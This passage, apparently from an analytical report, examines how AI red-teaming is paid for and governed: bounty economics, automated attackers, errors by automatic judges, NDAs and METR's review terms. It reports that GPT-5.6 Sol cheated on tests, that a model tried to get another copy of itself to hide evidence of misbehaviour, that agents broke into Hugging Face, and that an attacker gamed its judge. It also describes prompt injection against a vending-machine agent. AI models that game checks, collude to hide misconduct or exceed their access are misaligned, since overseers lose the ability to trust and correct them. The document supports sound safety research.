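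For longer tasks, the payer can set a quality standard. In July 2026, Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) offered $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task for evaluating AI answers about cybersecurity and writing realistic test scenarios. Mercor said pay would depend on quality and offered weekly bonuses to the best performers. At the lower fee, a task pays $70 an hour if it takes 25 hours and $35 an hour if it takes 50. Mercor also offered to move people who kept up their quality to hourly pay, which suggests it expected them to prefer it.

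### What prizes pay

The 2025 agent challenge had a $171,800 prize pool and produced about 62,000 successful attacks, or breaks. That averages about $2.77 per break and just under 10 cents per attempt. Nobody was paid at either rate, because most entrants won nothing and some prizes were not for breaks.

The 161 winners averaged about $1,067 each, but the top ten took $53,712, or 31 per cent of the pool, according to figures published by Gray Swan. Each of the top five had 924 different breaks, yet their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, or about $4 to $10 a break. The entrant who finished fourth won the most.

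Speed probably explains much of that gap. The ranking prizes for first and fifth place differed by only $1,000, while larger differences came from the other prizes, including the awards for first breaks. An entrant who spent an extra day on an unusual attack risked losing several of those awards to faster rivals.

Anthropic's public demo in February 2025 paid participants even more unevenly. Four winning entries received all $55,000 in prizes, while two participants who passed seven of the eight questions got nothing. Averaged over the roughly 3,700 hours that participants spent, the prizes came to about $15 an hour, or about $8 without the extra prizes that Anthropic added afterwards.

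Anthropic's earlier invited bounty paid slightly more on average, about $20 an hour ($95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours). Because the hours are uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from about $13 to $29.

These averages show why prizes appeal to developers. At $105 an hour, $55,000 would have bought Anthropic about 524 hours of a specialist's time, a seventh of the hours participants spent. Prizes are less of a bargain than this suggests if a specialist's hour is worth more than a typical participant's.

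Even successful competitors may earn little. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the Bosnian edition of an article from May 2026, describes Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. He earned $10,000 over nearly a year by taking part in more than 1,000 challenges in Gray Swan's Arena, or less than $10 a challenge. If each took half an hour, that would be less than $20 an hour.

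### When a bounty beats an hourly job

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first expert to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. An expert with probability p of winning after h hours of work earns an average of $25,000p/h per hour.

For h hours of work to pay as much on average as consulting at r dollars an hour, the chance p of receiving the $25,000 must be rh/25,000. At the $105 rate for biosecurity specialists, an expert needs a 16.8 per cent chance for 40 hours of work and a 42 per cent chance for 100 hours. An expert who could earn $70 an hour elsewhere needs an 11.2 per cent chance for 40 hours.

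Anthropic's demo suggests that few people have such good odds. The company judged that one entry in 339, or about 0.3 per cent, contained a universal jailbreak. At those odds, 40 hours spent on OpenAI's bounty would earn about $1.84 an hour on average. However, OpenAI selected its participants, who were probably more skilled on average, and those in the demo spent only about 11 hours each.

An expert must also be the first to find a jailbreak. If n equally skilled people each have an independent chance s of finding one, and those who succeed are equally likely to be first, each person's chance of winning is (1 − (1 − s)^n)/n. With five people who each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak, that is 16.6 per cent, just below the break-even point for a $105 hourly rate. With no competitors, the same expert would have a 30 per cent chance of winning and could expect $187.50 an hour.

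A rule that pays only the first finder also gives later finders little reason to report. Their reports would still be useful to the developer, because a jailbreak that three people find independently is probably easier to find than one that only one person finds, and a criminal is more likely to find it too.

Even at the break-even point, most people will prefer consulting because its income is certain. An expert who spends 200 hours on five such bounties, each with a 16.8 per cent chance of winning, has about a 40 per cent chance of earning nothing, while consulting for the same time would pay $21,000.

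The prize also affects when an expert gives up. For an expert who can earn $105 an hour consulting, another hour is worthwhile only if it brings at least a 0.42 per cent chance of winning. Each failure makes a jailbreak seem harder to find, so an expert motivated by money may soon give up on a well-defended model. An hourly contract would keep the expert working, and the developer would learn more if no jailbreak were found. Some participants will continue anyway because they enjoy the puzzle.

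These sums leave out OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success, which an expert could not count on. The bounty's secrecy terms also made it harder for participants to use their work to get later jobs.

A bounty also directs attention to whatever the developer defines as success. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, so people hoping to earn money from it have reason to look for other problems. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming still has no standard way to measure success, which leaves each developer to choose its own.

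Even when the rules are clear, paying bounties fairly depends on reliable grading. In its demo, Anthropic found that its automatic grader had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and about 10 per cent on one of the eight questions. Most users ran the grader again, and Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 per cent of submissions. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short. Such an error could cost a bounty hunter thousands of dollars but would not stop an hourly worker from being paid.

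### Disturbing work and weak protection

Red-teamers may have to write in the voice of a racist or a child abuser, then read what the model produces. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that this can hurt testers differently from only viewing such material, because they help to create it. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers.

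People may feel distress even when they know the other party is a machine. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who gave apparent electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text.

Anthropic's 2022 study found much less distress. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers how upset they felt after a task, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 0.31. Some workers called the tasks fun. But only 15 people answered the survey, and they had reviewed transcripts rather than carried out the attacks. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. A contractor assigned to test for violent content may have less choice.

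Nobody knows how common serious harm is among red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues did not survey them and relied heavily on parallels with content moderators, actors, therapists and conflict photographers. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a research workshop proposal, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) found few if any studies of red-teaming as work and noted that NDAs often hide it from researchers. The workshop's organisers included people who led red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, so some people in the industry share its critics' concern about testers' welfare.

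The way testers are paid can ease or worsen the strain. Online safety specialists told Anthropic that strict quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful material, and they recommended paying for time. Anthropic paid reviewers at least $20 an hour but continued to pay most of the attackers by the task. Hourly workers can slow down after a distressing conversation without losing income, unlike people racing for a prize.

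Contractors may also have trouble getting mental health care afterwards. Pendse and colleagues point out that many red-teamers are not full-time employees of the companies they support, so they may lack benefits that would help them afford it. Gillespie and colleagues add that outsourcing work to scattered contractors makes it harder to trace and protect. Employees have more security but may not be free to refuse a red-teaming assignment.

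Two advertisements suggest that contractors do not always get a higher rate to make up for this. In August 2026, Spectrum Labs' *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026) offered a salary of $150,000 to $178,000 for a job that included red-teaming. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, that is $72 to $86 an hour, almost the same as the $70 to $84 that Mercor offered its European contractors. An employee would normally also earn that rate during holidays and quiet weeks.

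Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer*, an advertisement for a contract role, asks for at least 30 hours a week, which is close to a full-time job. OpenTrain's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* offers $50 to $90 an hour for about 20 hours a week, but only for one to three months. Contractors at Scale AI have sued over their treatment.

### Learning, reputation and jobs

Competition organisers reply that participants gain more than money. The top ten in the 2025 challenge won job interviews, and Gray Swan has taken on some of its Arena winners. For someone without a relevant degree or industry contacts, a high rank may be the best available proof of skill.

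People also learn from the work and enjoy it. Salia Asanova, one of the two people on the team that found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demo, told HackerOne that the experience was a reminder that testing methods can evolve as models improve. Bettridge told Forbes that he began because watching models fail was funny, and later came to think the work was important.

This is a good answer for people starting out or competing in their spare time, but it is less convincing as a general defence of low pay. With ten interviews for nearly 2,000 entrants, most get no job prospect from the contest, and Bettridge already had a salary from Blizzard. The organiser, Gray Swan, also gets lasting value from the entries, because it uses Arena attacks to train both its automated attacker and Cygnal, a product that blocks harmful requests and answers.

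Pay affects who takes part as well as how they behave. A contest with uncertain prizes will mostly attract people who have other income, enjoy the challenge or want to enter the field. An established virologist gains less from a leaderboard ranking and can earn $105 an hour elsewhere, so a developer that needs virologists will probably have to pay for their time.

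## Who finds the failures: experts, crowds and automated attackers

To test a model's advice about viruses, for example, testers need to know how to get past the safeguards that block it and enough virology to tell whether it is likely to work. They also need to know how real attackers operate, including what attackers can find out about a target and what they would do with a model's help. Few people have all three skills, and a test can go wrong if any one is missing.

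A virologist who asks 50 dangerous questions plainly and gets 50 refusals has learned little about what a good jailbreak would unlock.

Skill at jailbreaking only partly makes up for missing subject knowledge. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had Scale AI's experienced red-teamers try to get answers to 43 biology questions from a model whose makers had tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to produce jailbreaks in the usual 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and let them spend 240 hours in total. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, but lower than in any of the study's general tests. The researchers suspect that attackers need training in a field to extract highly technical knowledge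 about it.

Testers who don't know how criminals work may spend days on an attack that depends on details an outsider couldn't easily learn. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their competition gave entrants such details. Testers can also dismiss a flaw that an experienced hacker would combine with another, as CAISI almost did with ChatGPT Agent.

Whoever grades the answers needs subject knowledge too, or a confident but useless recipe may count as a success. Some studies don't check whether answers are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated grading, human labellers judged whether a model had complied with a harmful request, not whether its answer was accurate, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. That is a reasonable way to test refusals, but it doesn't show how much an answer would help an attacker.

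### How an automated attacker works

An automated red-teamer works in a loop, as human red-teamers do. An attacker model generates an attack, the target model responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker uses the result to revise its next attempt. The judge may be a simple program or another language model. The loop continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker that saw the result of each attempt and could revise its approach with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could revise succeeded more often, especially when it had many attempts.

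OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its internal automated attacker, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

OpenAI had found that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In early experiments for GPT-Red, an attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI added defenders with different strengths.

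The attacker also needs rules, because an attacker that could rewrite the whole task would succeed without revealing a real weakness. GPT-Red can usually alter only something an outsider might control, such as one search result or a downloaded file. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for them.

Developers have used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in evaluations of frontier models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers both Shade and Gray Swan's human competition. Haize Labs published dspy-redteam, which adapts general software for improving prompts to attack models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the tool as similar to an automated search they built.

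Developers also build their own automated attackers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes software that writes a malicious email, observes how an AI agent responds and refines the email. OpenAI trained an attacker to test its Atlas browser agent, and expects such attackers to become more capable as their underlying models improve.

### People against machines

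In 2024, human red-teamers clearly outperformed automated attacks. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, Scale AI's red-teamers tried to get 240 harmful requests past each of four defences. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. Up to two reviewers and a language model then checked the reported successes. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, people's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of six automated attacks combined. The fourth defence, Gray Swan's Cygnet, had stopped every automated attack in its original paper, but people got past it on 70.4 per cent of requests.

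Each automated attack had one turn, whereas about 92 per cent of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. The study therefore compares multi-turn with single-turn attacks as much as it compares people with machines. Scale AI sells human red-teaming, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

By October 2025, people's lead over automated attacks had narrowed. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, ran a competition with more than 500 participants and an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. Together, the participants broke every scenario, while the search broke 69 per cent with up to 800 queries for each. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75 per cent and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

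A crowd has a large advantage when a scenario counts as broken if anyone breaks it, because each extra person raises the chance of at least one success. The search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have done much better. They also suspect that some entrants used scripts to submit attacks repeatedly, so the human results may partly reflect automation.

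In OpenAI's July 2026 comparison, GPT-Red scored 84 per cent and people 13 per cent, which appears to reverse the result. But it is unclear what the 13 per cent measures. *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement, describes it as the share of scenarios in which people succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues describe an average attack success rate. If it is the average for individual human attacks, the crowd as a whole could have succeeded in many more than 13 per cent of the scenarios.

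*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of problem to a flawed medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Similarly, comparing a crowd's combined success in one study with an average in another can't show how quickly machines have caught up.

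OpenAI's experiment suggests that machines now beat the typical competitor at prompt injection when the target and goal are fixed. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, roughly matched the human average without practising on the target. It did much better when it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still. However, OpenAI built GPT-Red and ran the comparison on its own copy of the competition. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the company does not share GPT-Red.

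Machines are also much faster than people. *AIRTBench* (Landers, 2025) tested models on 70 hacking challenges from the security firm Dreadnode, where Landers works. Models often took minutes to solve challenges that usually take people hours or days. On average, they succeeded in 49 per cent of prompt-injection attempts, but even the best succeeded in less than 26 per cent of attempts to exploit the underlying computer system or reconstruct a model's hidden data. That gap may have closed since then. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on Irregular's simulated network attacks in 2026, though those were different tests.

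### When the judge is wrong

An automated attacker can elicit more answers than people have time to read, so testers usually rely on an automatic judge. When successful attacks are rare, even a judge that is rarely wrong can report more false successes than real ones.

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, 1 per cent of which succeed, and the judge is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The judge correctly identifies 98 of the 100 real successes, but it also counts 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The developer receives 296 reported successes, and only about a third are real. The reported attack success rate is almost three times the true rate of 1 per cent.

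More generally, if p is the true success rate and e is the judge's error rate, the share of reported successes that are real is p(1 − e)/[p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]. The table applies this formula to 10,000 attempts with the same 2 per cent error rate.

| True success rate | Real successes | Successes the judge reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,160 | 84% |
| 1% | 100 | 296 | 33% |
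| 0.1% | 10 | About 210 | 5% |

The better a model's defences, the more likely it is that a reported success is a judge error. Judge errors also hide differences between models. In the example, true success rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent differ tenfold, but the reported rates would be 2.1 and 3.0 per cent.

Real judges can be wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two collections of answers, 730 in all. The best judge wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attacks as successes in one collection and 3.9 per cent in the other. At 3.9 per cent, the judge in the example would report about 386 false successes and at most 100 real ones. Another judge agreed with the human labels 85.5 per cent of the time on the second collection, yet more than a third of the successes it reported were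 false. These error rates may not apply to a campaign in which most answers are plain refusals, which should be easier to grade.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for four automatic judges tested on answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often little better than chance. The paper's counts suggest that people considered about 78 per cent of the 6,642 flagged answers harmless, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. Because the labellers saw only flagged answers, the study provides little evidence of how often judges miss successful attacks.

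Attackers can also learn to exploit a judge. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful, so it collects the judge's mistakes along with any real successes. Training an attacker against a score creates a similar problem. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker had learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores did not measure how well the defence worked. They checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

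*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) argues that reported success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes a method that replaces one open-ended judgement with several simpler tasks and accepts some missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives. That trade-off makes sense for comparing models. A developer looking for flaws to fix might prefer a more sensitive judge, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a jailbreak the judge missed.

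The problem is smaller when success is an action that software can check. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the indirect-injection competition, a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, but no comparable program can check whether instructions for growing a virus would work.

### What paid people still add

Gray Swan claims that people still find attacks that machines miss. Its *Test Safety at Scale* counts more than 23,000 people in the firm's Arena and advertises a depth and diversity that "no internal team or automated tool can replicate". Zou (2025) makes a narrower argument for the firm in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warning that fixed tests give developers false confidence because their attacks don't adapt to the model.

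Automated attackers such as GPT-Red do adapt, so Zou's argument doesn't show that people are still necessary. GPT-Red has also found a type of attack that OpenAI considered new at the time, though other researchers discovered it independently. According to OpenAI, the attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some evidence suggests that new human attacks still expose weaknesses that old ones miss. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 indirect-injection competition against GPT-5.6, a human reviewer found that the only reported success was a grading error. Yet attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios and methods also differed, so the newer attacks may not be the only reason for the different results.

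People can also notice failures that nobody asked them to look for, as GPT-4o's testers did when the model imitated their voices. An automated attacker rewarded only for a stated goal has no incentive to report anything else. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's results don't make it universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it doesn't try.

The case for paying people is stronger for grading specialist answers. Li and colleagues graded their biology results by hand because their automatic judge wasn't suited to the subject. Better automatic judges could reduce this work, but studies such as Mu's measure agreement with human labels, not whether a procedure would work in a laboratory.

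Experts can check just the answers that the judge reports as successes. If a biologist who earns $105 an hour takes ten minutes per answer, checking the 296 reported successes in the example would cost about $5,200, compared with $175,000 for all 10,000 answers. The cheaper check would remove the false successes but not find the two real ones that the judge missed. A developer could estimate how many it missed by having the biologist read a random sample of the rejected answers.

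It is less clear how much people still add to a test's realism. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order. But OpenAI had given GPT-Red the goals, a description of the system and the simulation. A criminal would have to choose a target and learn how it worked. People who have investigated fraud or break-ins may be better at designing tests that include those steps.

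Developers still use human red-teamers. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, and Gray Swan held further rounds of its indirect-injection competition in July and August 2026.

Outside testers may find it hard to match the developers' own tools. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the later training of its recent production models, which few red-team firms could afford. It also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 in the copy of the competition. This shows that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but an attacker using different methods might do better, so an outside firm could find new failures even with a weaker tool.

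## What testers may not say

An outside tester who finds a failure that the developer missed may not be free to tell anyone else. Developers usually have testers sign an NDA before testing begins and rarely publish the contract. The public can learn the terms only from the summaries that developers give to applicants and the notes that some evaluators add to their reports.

OpenAI told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that the work might remain confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their own research and take other jobs. The company noted that it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, but it decides which ones to release. A member whose finding is left out would normally need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

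### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used the same secrecy terms in several bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons. In a bounty that opened in July 2025, it put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA (OpenAI, 2025). It repeated the sentence in its terms for GPT-5 a month later (OpenAI, 2025) and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It then made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward (OpenAI, 2026).

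| Opened or announced | What earned the top reward | Top reward | Published secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | One prompt that unlocks ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | NDA on prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| August 2025 | The same | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | One prompt that unlocks five biology questions | $25,000 | The same |
| July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | An NDA, with no details in the announcement |

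OpenAI did not say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had won the $25,000 for GPT-5.5. It raised the reward for that model too, which suggests that nobody had, because the April terms paid only for the first universal jailbreak. But OpenAI may have decided to pay for a second one. Participants who knew the answer could not reveal it without breaking the NDA.

The public can therefore learn little from silence after a bounty. Suppose a bounty has a 30 per cent chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and the developer would announce one with probability t. If the developer announces nothing, the chance that someone found one is 0.3(1 − t)/(1 − 0.3t). That chance is zero if the developer always announces a jailbreak, about 18 per cent if it does so half the time, and still 30 per cent if it never does. Silence is harder to interpret when the programme is permanent, because there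 is no closing date after which readers would expect a result.

Anthropic, by contrast, published detailed results from the bounty and public demo of its Constitutional Classifiers, and one winner later discussed the experience with HackerOne. Those tests also concerned weapons, so the subject alone does not prevent a developer from publishing results.

### The clauses that matter

OpenAI's four categories of secret material carry very different risks. Anyone can copy a working prompt, and a completion may contain dangerous instructions. A "finding" could be just the fact that a jailbreak exists. "Communications" could include an email in which the developer disputes a tester's severity rating or declines to fix a problem. Attackers would gain little from that email, but it might be the best evidence of how the developer handled the report.

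Neither the network's terms nor the published bounty terms give an end date for secrecy. A prompt becomes less dangerous once developers have fixed the flaw it exploits, but accurate instructions for making a toxin stay dangerous. A contract could let testers describe a flaw in general terms after a set date and still keep the instructions secret permanently.

Depending on the publication clause, a developer may have the right to comment on a draft, remove confidential details or block the whole report. A developer that can only comment has to persuade the tester to make changes, but one that can block the report can do so without a good reason.

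A non-disparagement clause bars criticism even when the critic relies only on public facts. OpenAI mentions no such clause in its published terms for the network or the bounties, though the full contracts may contain one. A broad NDA can have a similar effect. It might let testers say that a model's safeguards are weak but prevent them from giving the evidence, so a developer could dismiss the criticism as unsupported.

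OpenAI's published bounty terms also contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator or an affected company. This could matter to other developers, because many attacks in the 2025 agent challenge worked on more than one company's models. A bounty hunter who breaks GPT-5.6 might suspect the same prompt works on a rival's model, but could not send it to the rival without OpenAI's consent. Whistleblower laws may override an NDA when a tester reports a crime, but having a weak safeguard is not usually a crime.

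Testers in the United States also have no clear regulator to warn. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent.

### How METR's reports go through review

METR's reports show how company review works in practice. METR, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for evaluating models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It must still accept confidentiality terms to see anything nonpublic.

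METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI reviewed the public report. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details and wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model that OpenAI had answered. He wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

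In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. Readers of the GPT-5 report could not see the full wording of those answers.

METR described the terms more fully in November 2025, when it tested the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

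An informal understanding protects a tester only while the developer chooses to honour it. It is also unclear why a report needed approval from communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation, if the only concern was confidential information.

METR estimated that, on current trends, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time, six months later, at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. It assumed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in-house 60 days earlier. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers could check METR's published calculation but not that information.

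METR also published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained and used the model. METR had not independently verified these assurances, but the summary at least let readers see which of METR's conclusions relied on them.

Under the same review terms, METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It also disclosed that OpenAI had recorded the model trying to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval right to remove everything embarrassing.

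Anthropic has also shared confidential material with METR and let it disagree publicly. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to non-public documents and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

### Better terms and remaining pressure

METR obtained more editorial freedom in a study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies could withhold their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after their comments.

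Participating companies could withdraw without METR announcing it, as long as they did so before approving the use of their information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and withdrew. METR offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with developers.

METR also describes how those relations influenced what it wrote. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is often right, but if an evaluator demands stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, its report will be too favourable even though no contract requires it.

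OpenAI kept more control over METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

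They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and say this affected some of their decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. In November 2025, by contrast, METR reported that OpenAI's review had led to no changes in tone.

Both reports include a "redaction summary statement", which tells readers whether a company removed anything important to the conclusions. This is a useful compromise because the investigators have seen the missing material and can judge its importance without revealing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar check, which Anthropic made possible by showing METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report. But importance is a matter of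 judgement, and in the four-company study METR accepted the removal of some interesting supporting details without mentioning each cut.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. If a tester published a working jailbreak before the developer had a fix, others could use it to misuse the model. If the tester also published the model's answers, readers could use them without the model.

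Developers also let testers see things that would help competitors, such as an unreleased model or its private reasoning. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and a version of the model with its guardrails removed. During the Hugging Face investigation, it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR values developers' ability to share technical details in confidence, and thinks it is reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks. Without an NDA, developers would probably share much less, so testers would find less.

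Testers must also protect what they receive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what in order to reduce the risk of leaks by its own staff. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a similar attack on a less careful tester could expose an unreleased model or a collection of working jailbreaks.

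These reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than others.

| Information | Reason to keep it secret | When a developer could reasonably release it |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompt | Others can copy it | After a fix, if it no longer works on any widely used model |
| Dangerous answers | They remain useful to attackers after a fix | Never |
| Features of an unreleased model | Competitors could benefit | Usually at launch |
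| Number and severity of jailbreaks found | Attackers may look for them before a fix | After a short, fixed delay |
| Hours of testing and number of testers | Very little | With the system card |
| The developer's rights over the report | Very little | With the report |

A developer might object that disclosing even the existence of a jailbreak helps attackers, since people search harder when they know there is something to find. This is a reason to delay disclosure until the jailbreak is fixed, or until a set deadline if the fix takes too long, but not to keep it secret permanently. OpenAI already acknowledges that its models probably have some universal jailbreaks, so an attacker learns little from hearing that testers found one. But a hospital choosing a model would want to know how long it took them to find it.

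Developers also fear bad publicity, and METR worries that embarrassing reports may lead them to stop inviting outside testers. That may well happen as long as outside testing is voluntary. But the same fear could justify hiding almost any serious failure, so a contract needs to distinguish material that would help an attacker from material that would only embarrass the company.

OpenAI's biology bounty accepts only approved applicants, while its bounty for ways to extract users' private data is open to the public, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI could also distinguish between kinds of information within the biology programme, for example by letting participants confirm a win after it has fixed the flaw.

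### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation need not sign an NDA, but they must usually accept the product's terms of service. If they try to make the model misbehave, the company may close their accounts or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to punish good-faith research.

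"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from some legal liability if they work in the public interest and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws, which commonly involve telling the company first and giving it time to fix them. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account bans. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still interrupt a study by banning the researcher's account.

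The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object that Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A company with that power could accept a flattering study and find bad faith in an embarrassing one, even if both used the same methods. Knowing this, some researchers might avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

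Developers reasonably worry about the technical safe harbour, because a criminal's early jailbreak attempts can look just like a researcher's. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, bans would stop working. A developer could reduce this problem by registering researchers in advance, perhaps with a university vouching for them. But whoever controls registration could exclude critics, so the developer alone should not decide who is registered.

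OpenAI's bounties meet only part of this demand. They let approved outsiders attack its models and reward them for success. However, in its April and July 2026 announcements, OpenAI did not promise participants protection from lawsuits or account bans, although the contracts may include it. Its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the company bans accounts that keep probing its safeguards.

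Someone who has not been invited to the private programme but happens to find a biology jailbreak in GPT-5.6 can either apply to the programme and sign an NDA, which may keep the finding secret, or publish a careful description and risk losing their account.

The risk is smaller with models that anyone can download, because a researcher can run them without an account. In 2025, METR published three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their most capable models for download, so testers need the company's continued permission.

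## Firms that depend on the companies they test

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR needs access from developers. A commercial red-team firm also needs paying customers, and the companies that most need its skills are often the ones whose models it tests. These firms fared very differently in 2026. Gray Swan raised $40 million, the owners of Haize Labs sold it to a company that buys small software businesses, and Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, then let them go within months.

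### Gray Swan's business

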